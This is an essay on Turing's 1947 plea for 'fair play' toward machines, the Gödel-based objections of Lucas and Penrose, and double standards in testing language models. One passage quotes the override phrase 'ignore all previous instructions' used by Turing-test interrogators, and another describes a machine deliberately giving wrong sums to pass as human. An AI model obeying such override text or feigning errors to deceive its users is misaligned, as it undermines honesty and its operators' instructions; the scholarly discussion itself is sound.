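# Turing's "fair play for machines" and double standards in judging AI

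## What Turing argued in 1947

"Fair play for the machines" is a phrase from a lecture that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave in London on 20 February 1947. Turing was answering an argument that mathematics sets a limit on machines but not on human minds. He replied that this comparison is unfair, because people forgive a mathematician's blunders and take years of schooling for granted, but would probably allow a machine neither blunders nor schooling. Fair play means judging a machine by the standard that people apply to a person doing the same task. Applying different standards to the two is a double standard, whether or not the difference is justified. Disputes over the abilities, possible consciousness and accidents of AI systems are often about whether such a difference is justified.

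### The lecture and the machine

Turing (1912–1954) made his name in 1936 with a paper on what people can calculate by following rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he reduced the vague idea of a "definite method" to the steps of a simple imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, and showed that some questions have no such method. He spent the war breaking German ciphers, then designed an electronic computer for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research institute.

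*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), given to the London Mathematical Society, was mostly about the engineering of the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. The National Physical Laboratory's executive committee had backed the plan in March 1946, but nobody had built the machine by the time of the lecture, and a small pilot version did not run its first program until May 1950. The ACE would store about 200,000 binary digits, which Turing thought comparable with the memory of a minnow. Its behaviour would depend on "instruction tables", his name for programs. The word "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing expected the ACE to do any job a human computer could do, but in one ten-thousandth of the time.

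Near the end of the lecture, Turing took up the common remark that these machines can only do what they are told. He granted that people would use them that way at first, but he then imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could occasionally modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have become unrecognizable, with the machine still doing worthwhile work, perhaps more efficiently than before. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own efforts, and he felt that one would then have to regard the machine as intelligent. Jack Copeland, the editor of his papers, knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Turing then raised a harder objection that the mathematicians in the audience could have made.

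### What no machine can do

The objection rests on a fact about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving formulae from them, so a clerk could check each step without knowing what the symbols mean. A formula is provable in the system if the rules lead from the axioms to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a statement one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another, because one can add it to the axioms. One could also add a false statement, so being provable is not the same as being true.

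Suppose someone wants a machine that takes any formula of a given system and reports whether it is provable. The machine can work through all possible derivations in order, and if the formula is provable, it will eventually find a proof. If the formula is not provable, the search never ends, and someone watching cannot tell whether the proof is very long or does not exist. In 1936 Turing proved that, for one standard system of logic, any machine that never gives a wrong answer will give no answer for some formulae, whatever its design.

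Turing's result, which concerns whether a machine can sort the provable formulae from the rest, differs from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system (one that never proves both a statement and its negation) with a modest amount of arithmetic in it leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. Turing called the two results "quite different" in 1936 and explained how they connect. If a consistent system proved or disproved every formula, a search through all possible proofs would always reach either the formula or its negation, and a machine could do the sorting. So if no machine can sort a consistent system's formulae, the system must leave some of them neither proved nor disproved. But a system can have such gaps even when a machine can do the sorting. In the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", the single letter *p* is neither provable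 nor disprovable, yet a truth table shows which formulae are provable.

The 1947 objection uses only the sorting result. From 1948 Turing cited that result together with Gödel's theorem as grounds for what he later called the mathematical objection. The argument became known by Gödel's name when the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later took it up.

### The closing passage

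The objector in the lecture gives a machine and a mathematician the same task. The machine must fail to answer in some cases. Faced with such a case, the mathematician would "search around" for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula. The machine's failure is established by a theorem, but the mathematician's success is only supposed. Turing did not challenge that supposition in 1947.

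His reply was to change the machine. Instead of sometimes giving no answer, it could give occasional wrong ones. Turing did not spell out how, but a time limit would do it: search for a proof for an hour, and if none has appeared, print "unprovable". Such a machine always answers, and it is wrong whenever the proof takes longer than an hour to find. The theorem guarantees some wrong answers of this kind, but it no longer guarantees any silence. (Printing "I don't know" at the end of the hour, which researchers now call abstention, would keep the machine free of error but leave the formula unsorted.)

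The objector will say that a machine which gets things wrong has failed too, and Turing answered by asking for fair play. A human mathematician also blunders "when trying out new techniques", he said, and people readily overlook this and let him try again, whereas a machine could probably expect "no mercy". The objector says that the mathematician "eventually" reaches a decision, but doesn't count the false starts and bad proofs along the way against him.

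Turing then argued that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," and added that several mathematical theorems state almost exactly that. The theorems show only that a machine which never errs at certain tasks must sometimes fail to answer. To conclude that such a machine lacks intelligence, one needs the objector's own assumption that an intelligent being would eventually get an answer. The theorems also don't rule out perfection at smaller jobs, such as adding two whole numbers. As Turing went on to point out, they leave open how much intelligence a machine might display if it makes no pretence at infallibility.

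Turing first asked critics to forgive a machine's blunders, and then asked them to take training into account. A mathematician has always had a long training, which Turing thought "not unlike putting instruction tables into a machine". He concluded that critics should not expect a machine to build up a great many tables on its own. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", he observed, so why expect more of a machine? This argument implicitly changes which mathematician the machine is compared with. The objector has in mind one who produces a new method of proof whenever one is wanted, while Turing has in mind an ordinary member of the profession, who mostly uses what he was taught.

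A critic can object to this plea that if the makers supplied the tables, then the makers did the thinking. Turing answered this objection in a report the following year, again with a classroom analogy. He wrote that a teacher is pleased when a pupil makes a discovery, but does not claim the discovery unless he had actually passed it on to the pupil.

Turing's last request was that the machine be allowed contact with people, so that it could "adapt itself to their standards". He presented this as the point about training put differently. But it is a further requirement, because training could in principle be finished before the machine is switched on, whereas contact has to continue while it runs. He suggested chess as suitable because the opponent's moves provide this contact automatically.

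### Two separate points

In this passage, Turing makes a claim about what is possible and a demand about how to judge machines. Neither entails the other, though it is easy to read them as a single argument that the theorems justify leniency toward machines.

Someone can accept the infallibility claim and still refuse fair play. If no machine can be both intelligent and free of error, a bank may decide that it wants an error-free machine, and continue to reject a machine for a single error while tolerating several from a clerk. The claim implies that the bank gives up intelligence in its machines by doing this, but not that it should change its policy.

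Someone can demand fair play and still think the infallibility claim is false. An examiner should mark two candidates for the same exam by the same standard, whether or not a perfect score is possible. That standard could also be strict. If the examiner counted every blunder by both the mathematician and the machine, the marking would be fair and both would fail. Turing's argument for leniency toward the machine therefore needed the further premise that people are already lenient toward mathematicians, and presumably should be.

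Turing needs both points to answer the objector. His infallibility claim limits the theorem to machines that never give a wrong answer, and under fair play the objector can't reject the other machines for making mistakes, since the mathematician makes them too.

In the same lecture, Turing applied a double standard of his own by asking for stricter checks on digital computers than on human ones. He said a human computer can usually use common sense to judge how accurate an answer is. With a digital computer "we can no longer rely on common sense", so the bounds of error must rest on proved inequalities. He also wanted programs to test frequently whether identities that ought to hold did hold, and the ACE to stop whenever a check failed. He based the stricter rule on a difference between the two workers, and such a difference can justify a double standard. His plea for fair play applied to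 machines "when testing their I.Q.", which is a different purpose from getting a correct number.

### Error as the price of new methods

Turing had the idea behind this plea before the lecture. In the proposal for the ACE, probably written in late 1945, he asked whether the machine could play chess. He answered that it could easily play a rather bad game, because chess requires intelligence and the machine as described had none. But he added that there were indications that one could make it display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Copeland thinks Turing probably had heuristic search in mind, which uses rules of thumb that usually find a good answer quickly but sometimes miss it. In a letter to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, probably from 1946, Turing described the drawbacks of using the ACE in a wholly "disciplined" manner. It would be uncritical when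 anything went wrong and would lack anything that deserved to be called originality.

Turing's 1948 report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, shows that the mathematical objection depends on requiring machines never to make mistakes. If one is "not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result", any given machine will sometimes be unable to answer. Turing replies that freedom from mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence", and he supports this with two examples from arithmetic.

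The first comes from a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a small boy. His teacher asks the class to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss at once writes down 483. The numbers rise by 3 each time, so there are 14 of them, and the first and last average 34½, which gives a total of 14 × 34½ = 483. Turing imagines a foolish master who tells the boy he should have added 18 to 15 to get 33, then added 21, and so on. "From some points of view" Gauss has made a mistake, since he did not follow the procedure, though his answer is right and he is obviously intelligent.

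For the second, Turing imagines a set of additions in which the first five are all evenly spaced series like that one. The sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. It looks like a series rising by 11, but the ninth term is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might not notice and use his shortcut again, multiplying 17 terms by an average of 111 to get 1887. The true sum is 1888, so this time he would be wrong, while the less intelligent children, adding one number after another, would probably have got it right.

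The two sums show that a wrong answer is poor evidence of stupidity, since the same insight produces both the quick success and the slip, but they don't show that intelligence has to produce slips. A more careful Gauss could have checked the sixteen gaps between the terms before multiplying, though he would have lost much of the time the shortcut saved.

Turing went further in a radio talk of about 1951. He said the danger of mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power of sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method. His only evidence was the "well known fact" that the most reliable people do not usually hit upon really new methods, which is an informal observation rather than a proof. He predicted machines that would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes make "new and very interesting statements".

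In the talk, Turing also sets conditions on the leniency he had asked for in 1947. The machine must produce true statements more often than one that prints every possible statement, which would include all the true ones but be worthless. It also would not convince anyone for long if it kept repeating one kind of error and could neither correct itself nor "be corrected by argument from outside". The machine with the one-hour limit fails this second condition, since it will call the same provable formula unprovable every time.

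Turing was also careful about training. He thought a machine's makers could easily arrange its lessons to give it a form they had intended all along, which would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He proposed that a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings should teach it, and that the mechanic who built it should take no part in the teaching.

Some readers take learning to be the main point of Turing's reply, because the talk moves straight from error to learning. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, takes the central point to be that a machine can acquire new methods of proof, through a process that includes making and correcting mistakes. A conference abstract, *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025), likewise holds that Turing had in mind an "enhanced" machine, not a static one. The 1947 wording gives mistakes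 more prominence than these readings do, but Turing had already called for a machine that can learn from experience a few sentences before he raised the objection.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the comparison between person and machine its best-known form. In his imitation game, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. He asked this in place of "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) traces the idea back to the 1948 report, where Turing describes a set of written rules that plays "a not very bad game of chess". It points out that a machine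 in the later game need not be perfect in every reply either.

Some people held that an interrogator in this test could unmask the machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low, and Turing prints it without comment. He also expected unplanned errors. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points to a later passage in Turing's paper where human-like fallibility arises as a by-product of teaching the machine, because what a machine has learnt never gives a completely certain result.

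A machine that has to fake bad arithmetic to pass the imitation game is hardly getting the fair play Turing asked for in 1947. Turing himself wrote that the game might be criticized because "the odds are weighted too heavily against the machine". A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing suggested that machines, in turn, might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can still be made to play the game satisfactorily. That answer doesn't address the case of a machine that thinks differently from a person and loses the game.

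## Whether fair play answers the argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing's objector of 1947 relied on a theorem about what machines cannot do, and one short program is enough to prove a limit of that kind. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) start from a checker, which is any program that reads the text of another program and reports "halts" (finishes running), "doesn't halt" or "don't know". In the simplest version, the checker always gives one of these three reports within a finite time.

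One can write a program that contains the checker. When the program starts, it runs the checker on its own text, which it can obtain by a standard trick. If the checker reports "halts", the program loops forever, and if the checker reports anything else, the program stops at once. Panigrahy and Sharan call this the Gödel program.

Suppose that the checker is never wrong. It cannot report "halts", because the program would then loop forever and the report would be false. It cannot report "does not halt" either, because the program would then halt. So it has to report "don't know", and the program then halts, even though the checker could not report that it does.

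Yet those few lines prove that the program halts, assuming the checker is never wrong. An engineer could rebuild the checker to judge this program correctly, but the rebuilt checker would have a Gödel program of its own.

The simple version works only if the checker always finishes. If the checker ran forever on the Gödel program, the program would also run forever, and the onlooker's proof would fail. The full proof avoids this problem by having the program inspect a written record of a checker's run instead of running the checker. It also covers checkers that use chance. If such a checker is never wrong, it has zero probability of reporting "halts".

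### Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) used Gödel's theorem to argue against mechanism, the view that minds are machines. His argument relies on Gödel's formula, which in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this formula, because the formula would then be false. The formula is therefore unprovable, and so it is true. A machine with fixed rules and starting assumptions corresponds to a formal system. So for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

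Lucas had considered the obvious repairs. If an engineer adds the unprovable formula as an axiom, the new machine has another formula it can't prove. If the engineer builds in a rule that keeps adding such formulae forever, the rule itself is still finite and definite, so there is still a formula the machine can't prove. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names one definite machine, and Lucas then finds something that a mind can do and that machine can't. The mechanist may try again as often as he likes, but to win he must name a machine and stick to it.

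The argument depends on the machine's consistency, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every formula, including Gödel's, so Lucas could not point to one that the machine cannot prove. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He said that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back. He added that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results.

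Lucas's argument is harder to answer than the objection Turing addressed in 1947. Turing complained that people forgive a mathematician's blunders but not a machine's. Lucas sets aside both human slips and machine malfunctions, and compares the mind and the machine when they are working properly. Pointing out that mathematicians make mistakes therefore doesn't show that he applies a double standard.

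Roger Penrose argued along the same lines in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but his conclusion was more guarded. Copeland quotes his conclusion from the later book that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. An algorithm is sound if it yields only truths. If mathematicians used one and knew it was sound, they would also know that its Gödel formula was true. The algorithm cannot derive that formula, so it could not be their whole method.

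That leaves two possibilities. The mathematicians' algorithm may be unsound, or it may be sound without their being able to know it. Gödel left the second possibility open. In a 1972 note that Copeland quotes, he allowed that a theorem-proving machine might match mathematical intuition although nobody could prove that it did. To conclude that the mind is not mechanical, Gödel added the premise that the human mind can settle every question about numbers.

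Penrose also found that his argument proved more than he wanted, because it works equally well against an "oracle machine", an imaginary Turing machine with a black box attached that answers questions no ordinary Turing machine can. He wrote that he would not blame readers who thought this destroyed his argument's credibility. This is a bigger problem for Penrose than for Lucas, because Penrose wanted a scientific theory of the mind and the argument seems to exclude most candidates. Lucas was content to say that no scientific enquiry could exhaust the human mind.

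### Turing's answers of 1950

Turing's (1950) short answer to the objection was that the theorem limits any particular machine, but people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Gödel's extra premise, but it is weaker against Lucas, whose argument needs only one formula per machine and does not require minds to be unlimited.

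Turing also went beyond the short answer. He granted that people feel superior when they catch a machine out, but called this a "petty triumph" over one machine, when other machines might be cleverer. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether a mind and a machine are the same, not which is superior. He is right that one guaranteed difference, however trivial, settles that question.

But Lucas still has to know that the machine is consistent. This may be easy with a small, simple machine, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it of a machine complicated enough to be a serious model of a mathematician. Lucas thought informal arguments were good enough, and that people must assume their own consistency if thought is to be possible at all. Perhaps they must, but it is still an assumption, and an onlooker can prove the conclusion about the Gödel program only by assuming that the checker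 is never wrong. The onlooker's advantage comes from standing outside the checker and trusting it, and a second machine that makes the same assumption about the checker can derive the same conclusion.

Suppose a mathematician who never says anything false takes the checker's place. A program telephones her and plays a recorded question, "Will this program halt?" The program loops forever if she says yes, and halts if she says anything else or stays silent for an hour. She cannot truthfully say yes, though a colleague who trusts her can prove that the program will halt.

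She can work this out herself, hang up and write the answer in a notebook. Lucas would say that a machine cannot do this, because it can take account of its own performance only by "becoming a different machine", with a new part added. But a checker with a second printer could do what she did, and if someone wired the program to read her notebook too, she would face the same problem again.

In his paper, Turing also drew a distinction that bears on Lucas's talk of slips. He separated "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that works exactly as designed prints something false. A machine that generalizes from observed cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion even when it is working properly.

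Lucas treats human inconsistencies as errors of functioning, and some of them are, as when a tired mathematician drops a minus sign. But he also mentions naive set theory, the common-sense way of reasoning about collections, which turned out to be inconsistent. The mathematicians who used it were correctly following principles that looked sound. Lucas is right that mathematicians reject such principles once they find the contradiction, but until then the contradiction is part of their settled method. So even a mind that never slipped might lack the consistency that Lucas's argument requires.

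Fair play blocks the inference from a limit on infallible machines to the superiority of people, because nobody has shown that people are infallible when they work by their normal methods. It does not improve the machine. A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can answer questions it previously left unanswered, but not necessarily correctly. Nor does fair play show that machines can think, since a machine that tosses a coin also answers every question and makes mistakes, and nobody would call it intelligent.

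In his conclusion, Lucas allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own. But he would no longer have called it a machine, because nobody could predict what it would do from how it was built.

### Machines that learn

Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, finds a different answer in Turing's work. He reads Turing as holding that no finite set of rules generates all the truths people can prove, and that there is no upper bound on those truths because people can invent new rules. On this reading, Turing concedes much to the objector and has to reply that machines can acquire new methods too.

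Copeland calls the resulting view a multi-machine picture of mind, in which each stage of a person's development is equivalent to a different Turing machine. He traces the idea to a letter of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, in which Turing imagined "different machines allowing different sets of proofs". On this view, Gödel's theorem may show that no single machine matches a mind over its whole life, but that would not rule out the mind being a machine at each stage.

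A Turing machine's table of instructions defines it, so a machine that rewrites its instructions becomes a different machine. Lucas counts this against the machine. But a mathematician who learns a new technique is still the same mathematician. If learning doesn't disqualify her, fair play requires a reason why it should disqualify the machine. Lucas's reason is that a conscious being is a unity that can reflect on itself without any extra part. That might justify the double standard if it were established, but it is very close to what his argument was supposed to prove.

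Gödel raised a stronger objection to the multi-machine picture. In a conversation that Copeland quotes, he remarked that if the general plan by which machines develop is mechanical, then "the whole race can be summarised in one machine". A program sealed off from outside input, with fixed rules for changing its own rules, is a single machine from the start and has its own Gödel formula, so learning alone does not get around the theorem.

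Copeland guesses that Turing would have pointed to randomness, since Turing wanted learning machines to contain a random element. The contact with people that Turing asked for in 1947 would also give a machine material that its original program did not determine. It is a separate question whether either of these would lead a machine to more truths. Lucas had already conceded that nobody can outsmart a machine in so far as it acts at random, but objected that random behaviour does not look much like intelligence.

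### Why Turing wrote "almost"

In 1947 Turing said that several theorems state "almost exactly" that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He needed the "almost" because the theorems are about proofs and programs, not intelligence. Making the claim exact would require a definition of intelligence.

Panigrahy and Sharan come close to doing this, with three definitions. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain. A group of people trusts it if they assume it is accurate. The system is a human-level reasoner if it has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties, using the Gödel program. People who trust an accurate checker can prove that its Gödel program halts, but the checker can't report it.

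The definitions also show that this may matter little in practice. A single failure stops a system from being human-level, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Trust means assuming perfect accuracy, which few people would do with a real AI system. Oddly, this definition of trust also means that a checker can stop being human-level without any change in how it works. If nobody trusts it on Monday and everyone does on Tuesday, people gain a proof overnight that the checker cannot match. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they separate their theorem from the conclusions of Lucas and Penrose.

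The problem remains even if the task has a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it will not finish within *T* steps, but a trusted and accurate checker must report "don't know" on it unless the checker itself runs for nearly *T* steps. The problem also remains if the checker's probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. There is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which a checker that always finishes will always report "don't know".

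### Saying "I don't know"

These checkers can abstain, an option that Turing left undeveloped when he offered a choice between a machine that never answers and one that sometimes answers wrongly. In his radio talk of about 1951 (printed in Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, 2004), he admitted that a machine that works on indefinitely is not very satisfactory, but he compared it to the mathematicians who had spent hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem, then still unproved. The comparison extends fair play to machines that never answer, as well as to those that make mistakes. Those mathematicians could at least say that they did not know yet, and abstention lets a machine do the same.

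Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, show what abstention can achieve. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, and the problem is to choose how long to give each so that the total time is as short as possible. The solution is to use only the faster one, for 2 seconds. Changing the rates gives a different problem, and each problem has many equivalent wordings, because a number can be written as "1/2" or described by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. An AI reasons consistently if it correctly answers every wording of the same problem.

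The paradox is that requiring consistency leads to errors. If each problem has one fixed wording, there is an AI that gets every problem right. But an AI that must accept every wording and always answer will be wrong infinitely often, no matter how fast it is or how much memory it has. Roughly speaking, the errors arise when programs describe two rates that are equal or very nearly equal. The AI has to stop reading approximations at some point and choose a treatment, even though the next digit might have shown that the other one was faster. Given the AI's code, Bastounis and colleagues can write a question that the AI will get wrong. If the code is in MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the code.

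This limit differs from Turing's because each problem in the collection can be solved in some wording. A second AI that checks the first cannot catch all the errors either. But there is an AI that takes a time limit along with the question and either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that it needs the time limit, so it must be able to say "I don't know".

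They conclude that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish this. They also assume that a human-level AI must pass any version of the imitation game, and therefore must reason consistently about questions of any length. People don't meet that standard. If two programs each print the digits of a number, and the first billion digits agree, a mathematician may have no idea which number is larger. The limit applies to anyone who has to answer every time. People avoid it by declining to answer, and the machine can do the same.

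Bastounis and colleagues argue that abstaining makes a trustworthy AI possible, while Panigrahy and Sharan treat it as the way an accurate system falls short of people. They can both be right, since the first result concerns particular collections of problems and the second requires success wherever a human has a proof. Whether Turing's infallibility claim holds depends on how one marks "I don't know". If it counts as a failure of intelligence, the claim holds for tasks like these, but if it counts as a sensible reply to a hard question, a machine could be free of error and still show a good deal of intelligence. Marking it as a failure seems reasonable when a person in the same position could have found the answer, and unfair when nobody could.

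### A proof found by search and checked by machine

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimization problems are hard even to approximate slightly better than a standard method does. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the release. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules.

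The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the 372 results in it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she told him the text felt like the work of someone on psychedelics.

Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it. An infallible machine must sometimes fail to answer whether a formula has a proof, but checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Turing described mathematics in much this way in another letter to Newman of about 1940, which Copeland quotes, with people first hitting on a proof and then checking it. With Lean's check in place, mistakes in the search don't reach the final proof, though the search may still fail to produce an answer. Some of the results in the release have no Lean version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* relays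 a warning that some of these "could have issues".

None of this refutes Lucas, who expected machines to outdo human minds at particular tasks. His argument concerns one formula for each machine, and the Unique Games Conjecture is not that formula for Lean, since Lean's rules are enough to prove it. No proof in Lean could refute him, because if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove the formula he would choose. Penrose's claim was about algorithms that people can know to be sound, and nobody knows the model that did the searching to be sound.

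One could connect the model to Lean and publish only the proofs that Lean verifies. Users would have good reason to trust that the combined system never publishes a false result. If they are right, the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan applies to the system, so its Gödel program halts. Everyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system will never publish the proof.

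## Judging abilities and minds by the human standard

Turing called for fair play for machines while answering a mathematical objection, and most later writers on his test overlooked his plea. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, the philosopher Daniel Estrada (2017) turned it into a general rule for judging machines.

Estrada thinks Turing cared more about whether the judge in the imitation game is even-handed than about setting a benchmark for intelligence. Readers usually take the game as a benchmark, by which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell it from a person in conversation. Critics then object that conversation is a poor measure of intelligence. On Estrada's reading, a machine passes if it meets the standard that people already apply to a person doing the same task. People generally assume that someone who can hold a conversation is intelligent,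 so they should assume the same of a machine that can, however good or bad a measure conversation is. An interrogator who suspects "mere imitation" behind a machine's good answers is raising a doubt he would not raise about a person, and Estrada counts that as a change of standard.

Estrada concedes that a breach of fair play is not necessarily unethical and may not need correcting. For example, people might reasonably want stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for human drivers. His rule is therefore a way to identify double standards, but showing that any one of them should be removed requires a further argument.

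Estrada applies the rule to robots on the pavement. In 2017 San Francisco lawmakers restricted delivery robots, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians. Debates about robot rights are usually about whether a robot is a person, which a delivery robot plainly isn't. Estrada finds it implausible that such robots can suffer, so he also rejects a comparison with service animals. He compares them to lawyers and accountants, who act on a client's behalf as legal agents. An agent's right to operate depends on the job and on the agent's ability to serve the client faithfully, so a robot could have such a right without having a mind. He suggests that a robot might in time manage other robots that act for it, and eventually act for itself as a full legal agent.

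Turing said little of this. He was talking about I.Q. tests and did not mention rights. He asked that machines have contact with people so that they could adapt to human standards, and Estrada reads this as an early proposal for aligning machines with human values. This reading stretches a remark about chess, but it fits the spirit of the lecture. Rights are harder to derive from fair play. A human courier may use the pavement because she is a member of the public, and she would keep that right if she lost her job. A city could use the standard for couriers to decide how fast a robot may go and when it must give way, but not whether the robot may use the pavement at all.

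### Hiding the label

One remedy for prejudice is to hide from the judge which candidate is the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, did this with 284 participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with two unlabelled witnesses, one human and one machine, and then had to pick the human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

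Interrogators mostly made small talk, and they cited style far more often than knowledge or reasoning as a reason for their verdicts. They did best when they said something strange or typed commands meant to trip up an AI, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Estrada would probably object to such tactics, since he thinks hostile interrogation is unfair and that an intelligent person would also do badly under it. Hiding which witness was the AI removed one source of prejudice, but the witness who seemed most ordinary still had an advantage.

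### What a failed test shows

In most tests of AI, the judges know which candidate is the machine, and they argue about what its failures mean. Psychologists distinguish performance (what someone does on a given test) from competence (the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal). A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction.

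Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers distinguish performance from ability almost only when language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) do well. Researchers warn that a good score may not show real ability, but they take a bad score to show that the ability is missing.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a language model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". The researcher can ask the model to pick the better sentence by answering 1 or 2, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, found that the second method gives different and often better results. Answering questions about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while still tracking the grammar.

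An older dispute shows how the same problem can distort a comparison with people. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the clause between them. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

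Turing's request that critics take training into account applies well here. The examples mainly showed the models what the task was, which the people had also been told. This answers a critic's possible objection that the models had already processed far more English than anyone reads in a lifetime.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the related bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a researcher might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring the grammatical mistakes people make.

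Leniency can also go too far, because if researchers can blame every failure on some extra demand, no test could show that a machine lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions: the demand must worsen performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People often disagree about the second condition, as they did over a set of puzzles in 2025.

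### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and accepted a solution only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. The models also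 wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reads the paper as concluding that these models do not think, and objects that cognitive ability comes in degrees. The paper concludes only that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalize beyond a certain level of complexity, though its title invites the broader reading.

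Scoring only perfect runs makes a small error rate look dramatic. A solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right, with independent errors, completes eight disks without a mistake about 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁵), but ten disks only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, makes a similar calculation. Shojaee and colleagues answered that one model still collapsed after they removed the randomness from its choice of words. That doesn't answer the objection, because a solver with no randomness can still get one move in a thousand wrong, and its errors add up in the same way.

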